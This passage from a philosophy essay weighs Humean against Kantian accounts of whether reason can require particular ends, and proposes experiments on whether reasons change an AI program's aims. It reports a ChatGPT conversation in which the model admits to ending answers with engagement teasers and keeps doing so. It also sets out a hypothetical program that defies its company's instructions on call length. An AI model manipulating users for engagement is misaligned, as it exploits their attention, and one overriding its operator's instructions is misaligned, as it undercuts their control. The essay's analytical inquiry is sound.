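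But coherence does not determine which end should give way. Suppose the saboteur's controller assigns a value of 100 to wrecking a pump, which has a 50% chance of injuring a worker. If it assigns −60 to an injury, the expected value of wrecking the pump is 100 − 30 = 70, and it goes ahead. If it assigns −300, the expected value is 100 − 150 = −50, and it stops. Both valuations are coherent, so anyone who thinks reason requires the second has to explain why on other grounds.

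Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, offered an explanation, which she developed in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In outline:

1. When people choose an end, they regard it as worth pursuing.
2. Most ends are worth pursuing only because somebody has chosen them.
3. So people who choose ends must value their own capacity to choose.
4. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires valuing theirs as well.

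If this argument works, the saboteur is inconsistent, because he values his own capacity to choose and disregards the workers'. Humeans can reject the second step, since a person can want coffee without thinking that their choice gives coffee its value. They can also reject the fourth, because a person can value their own capacity to choose without valuing anyone else's, just as they can love their own children without loving every child. And the argument doesn't apply to an agent that pursues ends without regarding them as worth pursuing, as a controller that multiplies −100 by 0.2 presumably does.

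Humeans therefore have the better case against a duty to have particular ends. But they have a reason to want machines that can reconsider their ends, because a machine that can't will keep pursuing ends that rest on a false belief.

### Beyond text about ends

A language model can easily write an essay on whether an end is justified. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended an answer with a teaser. When he pointed this out, it replied that the teaser was intentional, and several paragraphs later it ended with another. It also told him that "want" was a figure of speech but that there was "optimization pressure" behind its tactics. Clark asks whether a system can describe its own incentive with complete candour and keep acting on it. His conversation suggests that it can, so a machine's assessment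 of an end should count as judgment only if it changes what the machine does.

Researchers could test whether reasons affect a program's aims. Suppose a program answers calls for a company and its target is to keep them short. In some trials its records show that short calls solve customers' problems, and in others that customers ring back because the program hung up on them. If the program gives up the target only in the second case, however the researchers word the records, reasons are affecting its aims. The researchers would also have to try targets unlike any in its training, since it might have learned a list of forbidden ones. They could do the same with the models that valued lives differently by nationality. Such a model may well write that nationality should make no difference, and the researchers would then check whether its later choices between lives change.

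Hume could still explain the program's behaviour if short calls were only a means to satisfied customers. Suppose, then, the company tells the program it does not care about its customers at all, and the program still refuses to hang up on them. A Kantian might say that the program has judged the end and rejected it. A Humean would say that training gave it a concern for customers that outweighs the target. Both explanations predict the refusal, and both apply equally well to a human employee who refuses. People call the employee's refusal a judgment without deciding which explanation is correct.
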